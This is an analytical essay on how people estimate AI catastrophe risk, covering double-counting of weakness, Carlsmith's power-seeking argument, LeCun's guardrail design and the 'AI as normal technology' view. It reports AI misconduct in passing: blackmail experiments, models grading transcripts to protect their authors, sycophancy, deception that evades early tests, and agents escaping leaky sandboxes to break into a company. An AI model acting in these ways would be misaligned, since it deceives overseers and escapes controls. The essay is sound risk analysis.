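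Suppose a skeptic puts the probability of highly capable AI at 0.2. When asked how likely such AI would be to cause a catastrophe, he pictures the systems he uses at work, which make things up and lose track of tasks. They seem easy to switch off, so he answers 0.05. If he had pictured systems that match people at most cognitive work, he would have answered 0.4.

| What the skeptic pictures | P(highly capable AI) | Conditional risk | Overall risk |
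|---|---|---|---|
| Today's weak systems | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Highly capable systems | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% |

His belief that AI is weak has lowered the estimate twice. It is rightly the reason for the 0.2, but it is also the reason for the 0.05, which he was supposed to estimate with that belief set aside.

The skeptic can also make this mistake in a subtler way. He might picture the future he expects, in which highly capable AI probably never arrives, and answer 0.08. But that is his estimate of the overall risk, which already includes the factor of 0.2, so multiplying by 0.2 again gives 1.6%. This error always multiplies the right answer by P(highly capable AI), so it misleads people most when they are most confident that AI will stay weak. It makes the risk look five times too small at a probability of 0.2 and fifty times too small at 0.02.

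To avoid the mistake, he has to imagine in some detail how he could turn out to be wrong. If he expects AI to stay weak because it has no stable model of the world, he now has to consider a case in which somebody has built an AI that has one. He can no longer take comfort from what today's systems lack. Other reasons for calm may survive. Grace points out that an AI needs long-term goals to have much reason for gathering power. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources to invest in better chess. If that is a good reason not to fear a dull machine, it is also a good reason not to fear a brilliant one. (Slow progress can support both doubts too, without anyone counting it twice.)

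### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that breaking a prediction into steps can make almost anything look unlikely, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His leading example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by what he already believed about Trump, when he should have judged them by what he would believe after seeing Trump get through the earlier ones.

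Yudkowsky also says that people overlook alternative routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed steps may not be necessary. He says they also prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so the product of their estimates approaches zero as the list of steps grows; five steps at 80% each give 33%.

Yudkowsky's complaint about Silver also applies to the skeptic who answered 0.05, because that skeptic did not change his beliefs enough after supposing that AI had become highly capable.

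Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post that estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Jeff Kaufman, who wrote the post, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that multiplying probabilities is sound if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, as his did. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a world that could scan frozen brains would probably have cheap, powerful computers. Our skeptic failed to make this kind of adjustment.

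Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine a string of surprises as vividly as if they had happened, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He still preferred them to a single guess. He noted that businesses better predict how many people will complete a purchase when they multiply the rates for each step. But a business can count how many visitors get past each step, and nobody has such counts for AI catastrophes.

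A more recent dispute shows how much depends on adjusting enough. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power at 2.6%. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them, and if that fails, a 70% chance that better methods succeed. If those fail too, he gave a 60% chance that people notice the danger and shut the systems down, and if they don't, a 20% chance that the AI cannot defeat humanity anyway. The chance that none of these happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, which gives the 2.6%.

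Bentham's Bulldog said that he was conditioning each step on the ones before it. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied that saying so is not enough. He especially objected that the blogger kept each step's probability moderate by appealing to a general sense that the future is uncertain. Harms showed that the same approach can just as easily make doom look likely. If someone vaguely assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance of doom over the whole century comes to 63%.

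Harms has a point about the middle steps. If ordinary training failed to align AI, that would be some evidence that alignment is hard, and so that better methods might fail too. It might also mean the failure was difficult to notice. Lowering the chances of success at those two steps from 70% and 60% to 40% each triples the result to 7.8%, which is still far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

### Carlsmith's estimate

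In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith builds his argument from a chain of premises about AI systems that can plan and that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power. He estimates the probability that each premise will be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
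| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all six premises, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate above 10%.

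He takes the worry about multiple stages seriously. In his comments on the later premises, he adjusts his estimates as he assumes the earlier ones. Once he assumes that dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, he thinks the probability of serious failures "goes up a lot". If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, he thinks things look dire, though he still gives humanity slightly better than even odds of stopping the damage from getting worse. He also tries a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. He admits that this check is weaker than it looks because he already had the longer version in mind. He also warns of the opposite error, that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

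A response to the report, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, puts the same three premises at around 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Both used the same three steps, so the method alone can't explain the gap. Most of it comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, rather than about capability. Carlsmith gives dangerous systems a 65% chance of becoming feasible, and his critic gives them 85%. If such systems are feasible, Carlsmith's remaining two numbers multiply to 7% and his critic's to 90%.

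Carlsmith said to hold his numbers lightly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### "It does not understand language" and "it will understand what we want"

The two doubts can be compatible even when the reasons for them conflict. For example, a skeptic might say that LLMs only predict words and understand nothing, but also that nobody should fear an AI following orders to absurd extremes, because any decent AI will understand what people mean.

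The fear of absurdly literal AI is old. In an early essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone whose mother is trapped in a building and who wishes for her to be farther from its center. The wish comes true in a way that doesn't keep her safe. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The lesson was that people care about too many things to list in an instruction.

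Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that LLMs have made much of this problem easier. He distinguishes two problems with getting help: your instructions may not capture what you want, or they may capture it but the helper may not want to follow them. Barnett says that MIRI's writers expected both to be hard. To solve the first, developers would need a function that can judge any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would.

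Barnett thinks that GPT-4, then a new OpenAI model, came close to specifying human values. It usually gave reasonable answers to moral questions, and it did what people meant instead of what they literally said. It also stated its judgments openly, whereas an AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. Developers can therefore describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it is good, and use the reply to guide another system. Barnett concludes that human values are easier to specify than MIRI had suggested, at least to the standard of an average human. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

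The argument depends largely on timing. A superintelligence could always have worked out what people want, but by then it might be too late for anyone to use its understanding. Developers instead got a machine that could discuss human values while it was still too weak to threaten anyone. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to master ordinary language only just before they reached AGI. In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early.

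In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that developers can shape what AI models pursue. They call AIs "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. They also count jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its rules, as a method of control. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, as Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. If Pope and Belrose are right, and models can also represent human values, as Barnett argues, alignment starts to look like a manageable engineering job.

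Critics reply that knowing human values is different from having them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares AI with people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. An AI could likewise understand its makers' intentions without wanting to fulfill them. On white boxes, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* similarly objects that developers have all of a model's numbers but understand little of what those numbers do, and that research may be too slow to close that gap. It adds that developers cannot retrain a model after an error that kills them.

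Harms doubts that training an AI on people's ratings will make it care about human values as well as understand them. Ratings reward what the raters like, which isn't always true or good for them. He argues that if slaveholders had trained a model this way, it would have learned to defend slavery.

Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports each side. Optimists can point to the better test results that Leike reports for newer Claude models. Garriga-Alonso's account, in which models learn values from human text, would help explain those results.

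The blackmail experiments that alarmed Marcus support the critics, because a model that can explain why blackmail is wrong may still commit it. Harms adds the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became a flatterer because it was trained on human approval. Another experiment is directly relevant to Barnett's plan to rely on a model's stated judgments. According to Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. About 74% of the grades were favorable. When the models were told instead that a good grade would lead to punishment, only 3% of the grades were favorable. This is a newsletter's summary of Anthropic's work, so the details may be wrong. If it is accurate, the models were not simply reporting what they thought of the transcripts, and developers who used such reports to steer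 another AI could make serious mistakes.

Barnett's narrow claim holds up fairly well, since models clearly can describe what people value. It is less clear that training makes them act on those values when the stakes are high. Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned and that current models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. Bentham's Bulldog had called them nice and friendly, but he conceded to Harms that their good behavior had more to do with their not being agentic. If that is right, using their friendliness as evidence about highly capable AI would again count weakness twice.

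A capability skeptic can't use Barnett's argument, because its first premise is that LLMs understand language and morals well enough to judge outcomes. Someone who thinks LLMs only string words together has to say the same about their answers to moral questions. Barnett is not a capability skeptic, and in a later post he says he isn't claiming that AI will never become smarter than humans.

The skeptic could argue instead that AI doesn't understand language now, but that a highly capable AI would, and so would know what we want. This position is consistent, and MIRI's writers would agree with it. But the AI would gain that understanding only as it became powerful, so the skeptic loses the advantage of having it earlier. The skeptic also still has to explain why the AI would care what we want.

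Other skeptics accept that LLMs understand language but expect highly capable AI to come from a different method. They face a milder version of the problem. Suppose one of them gives highly capable AI a 20% chance, made up of 5% for LLMs and 15% for other methods, and puts the conditional risk at 0.1 for a capable LLM that has absorbed human values from text and 0.5 for a system built another way. If highly capable AI arrives, there is a 75% chance that it is not an LLM, so the overall conditional risk is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.4. Someone who instead gives LLMs 15% and other methods 5% gets 0.2. Evidence that LLMs are easy to control should therefore reassure people less if, like Byrnes, they think LLMs are a dead end.

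### "It is unreliable" and "it is controllable"

Much of today's AI is both weak and controllable, so people can easily assume that future AI will be both too. A system that invents facts and forgets its task is unlikely to overpower anyone, and its operator can close the program. This kind of control comes from outside the system and works as long as the system can't get around it.

Other kinds of control depend on the AI's cooperation. For example, an operator may tell an agent not to delete files, not to send money, and to stop when asked. Unreliability undermines this kind of control. An agent that ignores an instruction once in ten thousand tasks may seem dependable to any one user, but if its copies carry out a million tasks a day, they will ignore instructions about a hundred times a day.

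Estimating conditional risk means assuming that the AI is highly capable. If it has also become reliable, the skeptic can no longer complain about its clumsiness or take comfort from it. If it remains erratic while gaining the skills of an expert hacker or strategist, its errors will do more damage and it will be harder to control from outside. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats safe behavior as the joint result of an AI's abilities, objectives and circumstances. People can make up for bad objectives by limiting the AI's abilities or circumstances, but Carlsmith leaves open how often they will succeed in keeping those limits in place after deployment.

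Grace describes incentives as another means of control, one that doesn't require good values. Even cruel people usually don't do anything too terrible, because it isn't in their interest. The same incentives might restrain an AI whose values are somewhat off. She suspects, however, that this works for a narrower range of values when the AI is more capable, since a very capable AI has less to fear from anyone else.

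One way to combine these claims consistently is to expect people to recover from early failures, since an unreliable AI that tries to seize power will probably bungle some of its first attempts. Carlsmith imagines AIs that steal money or take over infrastructure before people contain them. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on bans. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Bentham's Bulldog uses the same idea, giving a 60% chance that people would shut down misaligned AI after near misses.

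This hope depends on a period in which AIs are capable enough to cause alarm and clumsy enough to get caught. Carlsmith describes several ways this hope could fail. AI may improve so quickly that the period is very short, particularly if AI systems do much of the research. Companies that choose a safer but more expensive method may lose out to competitors. And a misaligned system with long-term goals may behave well for years after its release, until a grab for power is worth the risk. A system that can wait like that lacks the unreliability the skeptic was counting on. The skeptic therefore has to say how long the clumsy period will last and what people will do during it.

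### "It will cure diseases" and "it cannot be dangerous"

Some people who dismiss the risk also promise that AI will cure cancer. That promise assumes AI will be powerful, which is the opposite of capability skepticism. They contradict themselves if they dismiss the risk on the grounds that AI is too limited to do much harm.

The two doubts can't be kept entirely separate, because the skills involved overlap. Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power includes scientific research alongside hacking and military strategy. An AI that beats the best human scientists would meet his standard for advanced capability even if it could do nothing else on the list. MIRI's 2017 agenda describes a hypothetical superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer and is competent enough to do it, but does so by stealing resources, filling the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnapping people to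 experiment on.

But capability at science is only one of Carlsmith's conditions. The systems he describes must also make plans and understand how to gain and keep power. A program that predicts how proteins fold does neither, yet it might contribute to many cures. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that people will have no strong incentive to build the dangerous kind, mainly because collections of specialized tools may do the work just as well. Grace similarly suggests that an AI without goals could do almost all the same thinking, provided that a person looked at the objective, decided what needed doing and asked for it. The drawback is that the person has to keep doing that part of the job.

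Someone who expects tools like these to produce cures can consistently say that the tools will not seize power. But it goes too far to say that they cannot be dangerous, because people can misuse them. Harms notes that Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from misuse at 8%, about three times the risk he gave for misaligned AI.

An optimist who expects AI to run whole research programs by itself can't claim that AI is incapable of being dangerous, and has to argue instead that it would choose not to be. Barnett makes this kind of argument even for unaligned AIs, which he expects to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and buy property instead of overthrowing human institutions by force. He thinks their presence may well leave people better off, because trade can benefit both sides. The argument doesn't rely on AI being weak, so it is consistent with any amount of progress in medicine. It does require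 that AIs keep preferring trade with humans to taking what humans own, even after they become much stronger than we are.

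## How do people who hold both doubts fit them together?

Yann LeCun's two doubts are about different kinds of AI. He doubts that LLMs will ever match human intelligence, but he expects another kind of AI to become smarter than people and to be safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI mainly because they expect AI to gain power slowly.

### LeCun's doubt about LLMs

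LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, used to be Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, he wrote that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain. He guessed that human-level AI would take "years to decades" and that cat-level and dog-level AI would come first. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his public appearances, gives a shorter estimate of 5–10 years. Some of the people most worried about AI expect human-level AI about that soon, so his capability skepticism is mostly about the method for building it.

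One of his arguments against LLMs rests on a formula. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 5,000-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a wrong step, which is false of a model that checks its work and starts again. The slides also list reasoning and mathematics among the things LLMs are bad at, but LLMs have since solved some open mathematical problems, as Marcus and his co-authors acknowledged in 2026.

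His argument from data is harder to dismiss. LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. That is about 50 times as much data as the text that developers then used to train a large LLM, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. He concludes that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the world. (Much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, so counting bytes probably overstates the gap.)

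LeCun still holds this view. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports that he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris on September 16, 2026, that LLMs are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence.

He also writes in his slides that LLMs "are not controllable", because nobody can make them reliably truthful or harmless. He therefore agrees with Marcus that today's systems are both weak and uncontrollable, but he stays calm about them because they are weak. That calm was tested in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun blamed this and similar incidents on poor oversight. He said the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off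 environments where developers test their systems, were leaky and badly designed.

LeCun can consistently say that an LLM cannot reliably restrain itself and that good enough containment would hold it. But when he calls the incidents "totally preventable", he is saying that better engineers could have prevented them. One of the world's leading AI developers did not, even though LeCun considers that kind of agent weak.

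### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun wants to replace LLMs with what he calls objective-driven AI. An LLM produces its answer token by token, with the same amount of computation for each. An objective-driven system would plan before it acts:

1. A perception module turns sensor data into an abstract description of the current state of the world, with help from memory.
2. The system considers a possible sequence of actions.
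3. A world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. A task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which the system cannot change, check every predicted state along the way for safety.
5. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost and carries it out.

If the predicted states are s₁ to sₙ, the system looks for the actions that minimize

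**Task cost(sₙ) + guardrail cost(s₁) + … + guardrail cost(sₙ)**

Engineers already control machines this way and call it model predictive control. LeCun adds several levels of planning. In his example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The goal at the top level is to reduce the distance to Paris. To do that, the goal at the next level is to reach the airport, and to get there, the goal at the level below is to go down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level.

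Suppose a robot clearing a table has two plans. In the fast plan, it swings a kitchen knife past a child, for a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 100. The slow plan has a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost. The robot chooses the slow plan because its total cost is 3, compared with 101 for the fast one. Nobody has to train the robot to handle knives safely, because the guardrail is part of how it chooses. This is what LeCun means when he says that guardrails can make AI "safe by construction".

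But the guardrail can only check the states that the world model predicts. If the model fails to predict that the child will step forward, the fast plan costs 1, and the robot chooses it. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models, and preventing bad plans in situations the system is unsure about, among the problems still to solve. A valuable enough task can also outweigh a guardrail if the system adds up their costs. Making the guardrails absolute prevents this, but the system may still find a harmful plan that none of them rules out.

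The design also needs a good world model, the focus of most of LeCun's recent work. He thinks training a system to predict every pixel of the next moment of a video is a mistake, because most of the detail is unpredictable and irrelevant. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts only an abstract description of what comes next. By March 2024 his group had versions that learned to recognize objects in images and actions in videos, but it was still testing planning at several levels on toy problems. AMI Labs now says it is developing world models that let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails". No system near human level works this way yet, so nobody knows whether the guardrails would work in one.

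### Why LeCun expects the successor to be safe

Besides guardrails, LeCun relies on the claim that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He argues that intelligence and the desire to dominate don't go together even in humans, so there is no reason to expect that desire in a machine unless somebody puts it there.

He expects developers to solve the alignment problem through trial and error in sandboxes. He also compares writing objectives with making laws, which people already use to set goals for "superhuman entities" (presumably companies and other organizations). The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because legislators close loopholes after companies find them. That works because companies rarely do anything irreversible before legislators catch up.

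Trial and error has the same limitation, and it also needs working sandboxes. LeCun says the sandboxes used for LLMs in 2026 leaked. His plan requires much better ones, for systems that would understand the physical world and plan many steps ahead. Digital Watch reports that he compares the risk with that of airplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. But engineers learned much of what they know about airplanes from crashes that each left most of the world unharmed.

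### Byrnes's criticism of the design

LeCun first described the architecture at length in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Byrnes (2023) argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write the part its safety depends on. Byrnes and LeCun both think LLMs are a dead end and expect the successor to work somewhat like a brain.

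In the 2022 paper, a fixed module called the Intrinsic Cost computes a single number for the system's current "discomfort", and the system acts to keep this number low over the long run. LeCun suggested that discomfort could include pain, hunger (when the battery is low) and boredom (to encourage curiosity). He also suggested social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and disliking human pain. He described these drives in a few phrases and gave no code for them.

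Byrnes thinks the selfish drives would lead an AI to seek power. If it wants a full battery and suspects people may not recharge it, it has a reason to take control of the charger. Developers could leave out hunger and pain, but the AI may need curiosity to learn at all. Almost any other goal, even designing a better solar cell, also gives it a reason to seek power. If Byrnes is right, LeCun's claim about motives is true but beside the point, because an AI with no desire to dominate can still seek power if power helps it achieve another goal.

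The social drives might restrain the selfish ones, as they usually do in people, but Byrnes doubts that anyone can build social drives yet. LeCun describes them so briefly that Byrnes had to guess at the method. Byrnes guesses that people would watch video from the robot's cameras and answer questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" on a scale from 1 to 10. Developers would then train a neural network to predict the answers and lock it inside the module.

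Suppose the AI straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, and they deliriously thank it for keeping the drip on. The network would detect company, joy, praise and no pain, and might give a perfect score. Byrnes uses this example to illustrate how a network that learned from ordinary scenes can misjudge very strange ones, though he doesn't predict this exact outcome. Such mistakes are common, and a powerful planner searching for the highest score would tend to find them. The same thing can happen with the design's trainable "critic", which estimates how much discomfort a plan will bring. When the AI can invent new technology, many of its possible plans will be unlike anything the critic has learned from.

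Several readers defended the design. One pointed out that the module would receive the world model's abstract descriptions instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the network's mistakes less severe, but replied that people would then have to label descriptions they might not be able to interpret. Another suggested making the world model learn so slowly that it would change little in any five years, which would give people time to adjust their safety measures. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to the architecture that might answer Byrnes. It also recommends studying the architecture to practice finding faults, even for people who don't expect it to work.

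In August 2025, Hinton suggested building nurturing instincts into AI, and LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own plan. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun named subservience to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with many simple rules such as "Don't run people over". The simple rules are the most believable part, because engineers can measure the distance between a robot and a pedestrian. But a superhuman planner could do enormous harm without running anyone over. Only the broad guardrails would stop it, and engineers have no sensor that measures subservience or empathy.

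LeCun and Byrnes disagree less than it first seems. LeCun's 2024 slides list learning the cost modules as an unsolved problem, and Byrnes accepts that a kind brain-like AI is probably possible, because people are sometimes kind. They disagree about the order of the work. LeCun expects developers to solve this problem along with all the others. Byrnes compares that to bioengineering a new intelligent species and leaving for later whether it will care about people. He would stop the rest of the work until somebody has an answer, because otherwise researchers might discover, and even publish, how to build ruthless AI before they know how to build friendly AI.

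It is hard to say in advance who is right about the order, but the burden of proof falls on LeCun because his optimism about control depends on a component he agrees is unfinished.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to change a great deal too, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies.

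They divide progress in AI into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as LLMs, and companies turn them into applications. People and organizations then adopt the applications, and often have to reorganize their work to benefit from them. So a sudden advance in methods doesn't bring a sudden change in the economy.

Their examples show how wide the gaps can be. They collected about 50 kinds of software that predict how individuals will behave or fare, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child welfare, and found that most of it used decades-old statistical techniques. A tool for detecting sepsis in hospital patients illustrates why institutions are cautious. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly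 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to change their whole layout before they gained much from it.

They also cite a survey from August 2024, now more than two years old, in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, although its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The longer historical examples are stronger evidence, but AI may be able to help with its own adoption, which those earlier technologies could not do.

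Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they are less skeptical about capability than many of their readers assume. Their doubt is about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools and knowledge. They see AI as another such tool, which makes the people who use it more powerful as it improves.

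For this reason they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. Chess is an exception, since a grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they think few important tasks are like chess. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They specify acting against one's own interests because experiments often ask people only to change an opinion or give a small sum to charity, which many people do willingly.

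If more tasks turn out to be like chess, the comparison becomes less comforting, because a person who always accepts the machine's advice is formally in control but adds nothing.

### How people would keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a two-step chain in which growing capability gives AI systems power and that power leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they try to align the systems' goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from gaining much power.

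These skeptics don't think a person should have to approve every action an AI system takes, because people would soon approve everything without looking, or lose business to competitors who skipped the step. They prefer the methods that engineers use with other dangerous machines. Auditors would test a system before and after its release, and circuit breakers would stop it when it crossed a safety limit. Designers would give each system only the access its task requires and make its actions reversible where they could. Simpler and more reliable AI systems would monitor more capable ones. The skeptics expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

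They also think buyers will reject uncontrollable AI because it would make too many mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was careful and succeeded, while Uber was notoriously lax and had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media is their counterexample. Its companies competed for attention, research could not settle who was to blame for the harms, and regulators acted slowly. So a technology can spread for many years without anyone correcting it. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where commercial incentives for caution may matter less.

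They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements answered the question. Their main reason for doubt is that organizations don't hand important decisions to untested systems. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, and its owners shut it down long before they would let it run a factory.

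A deceptive AI could pass all the early tests and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals and that better AI helps them detect deception. This argument is reasonable for systems no more capable than the people and tools monitoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor state that condition themselves when they say control is much more tractable "if we are correct" that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance.

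LeCun argues that very intelligent AI would be safe. His argument may be weak, but it applies to the situation in which machines have surpassed people. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think people could control the AI they expect, but they decline to look further ahead, saying they don't know what comes after the world they describe. Their essay is optimistic about control throughout, but it therefore doesn't estimate the risk if machines did surpass people.

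### The exchange with the authors of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", a scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes AI automating AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replied to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within 2–10 years, and thinks the resulting systems would make any list of things AI can't do irrelevant.

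In November 2025 the two sides jointly published the essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that "things would not be normal at all" if people develop and deploy it within the next decade.

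Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely. In their view, no one can build strong AGI in a laboratory by making LLMs larger. It would have to learn through use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The "AI 2027" team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They also admit again that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

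The two sides also agree on much about safety. In their joint essay in Asterisk, both say that alignment is unsolved even for current systems, that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned, and that no current AI should control critical systems on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom many readers regard as the leading opponents of AI alarm, can accept these statements because they never relied on alignment. "AI 2027" predicts that other methods of control will fail as AI becomes superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think those methods will help to manage AI as it spreads.

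Before the joint essay appeared, they had renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and announced a book on the subject, which they planned to finish in late 2026 for publication in 2027. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The deadline for this test of their view is close, and whether any assistant has passed depends on how many kinds of errands it must handle and how often it may fail.

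### Slow progress supports both doubts

LeCun disagrees about a good deal with Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", but all three expect a long period in which AI is capable enough to cause visible trouble and too limited to cause a catastrophe. For LeCun, this is when AI is at the level of a cat or a dog. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) similarly summarizes his view as AI reaching the intelligence of a rat, then a dog, then a human. For Narayanan and Kapoor, it is the decades in which organizations learn to use AI. In his summary of their argument, the journalist Derek Thompson writes that technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

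The length of this period matters because correction takes time. Somebody has to notice a failure, work out its cause, design a remedy and persuade others to adopt it. If this takes two years, a twenty-year period allows ten rounds of correction and a one-year period allows none. A person who expects slow progress therefore has a good reason to be more optimistic about control. That reason still applies once highly capable AI exists, provided it arrived slowly, so this person isn't making the mistake of counting weakness twice.

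The drawback is that a skeptic can no longer fall back on one doubt if the other turns out to be wrong. In the invented example below, a skeptic thinks slow progress is nine times as likely as fast progress.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| P(highly capable AI by 2045) | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Conditional risk | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Contribution to overall risk by 2045 | 0.18% | 2.85% |

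The overall risk is about 3%, and 94% of it comes from the future with fast progress, which the skeptic considers unlikely. If he pictures only the slow future when asked about control, he will put the risk given highly capable AI by 2045 at 1%. The correct figure is 11%, because the arrival of such AI would be evidence of fast progress and would raise its probability from 10% to about 35%. If he learned today that progress was fast, his estimate of the overall risk would rise from 3% to 28.5%, since both of his reasons for calm would weaken together.

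### If progress is fast

LeCun's position would be weakest if the fast progress came from LLMs. The world would then have highly capable systems of a kind he has called uncontrollable, and his argument for safety would not apply to them, because it relies on guardrails in a different design that nobody had used. If the progress came from world models instead, developers would at least be using his design, but they might pass cat-level and dog-level AI too quickly to learn much from either.

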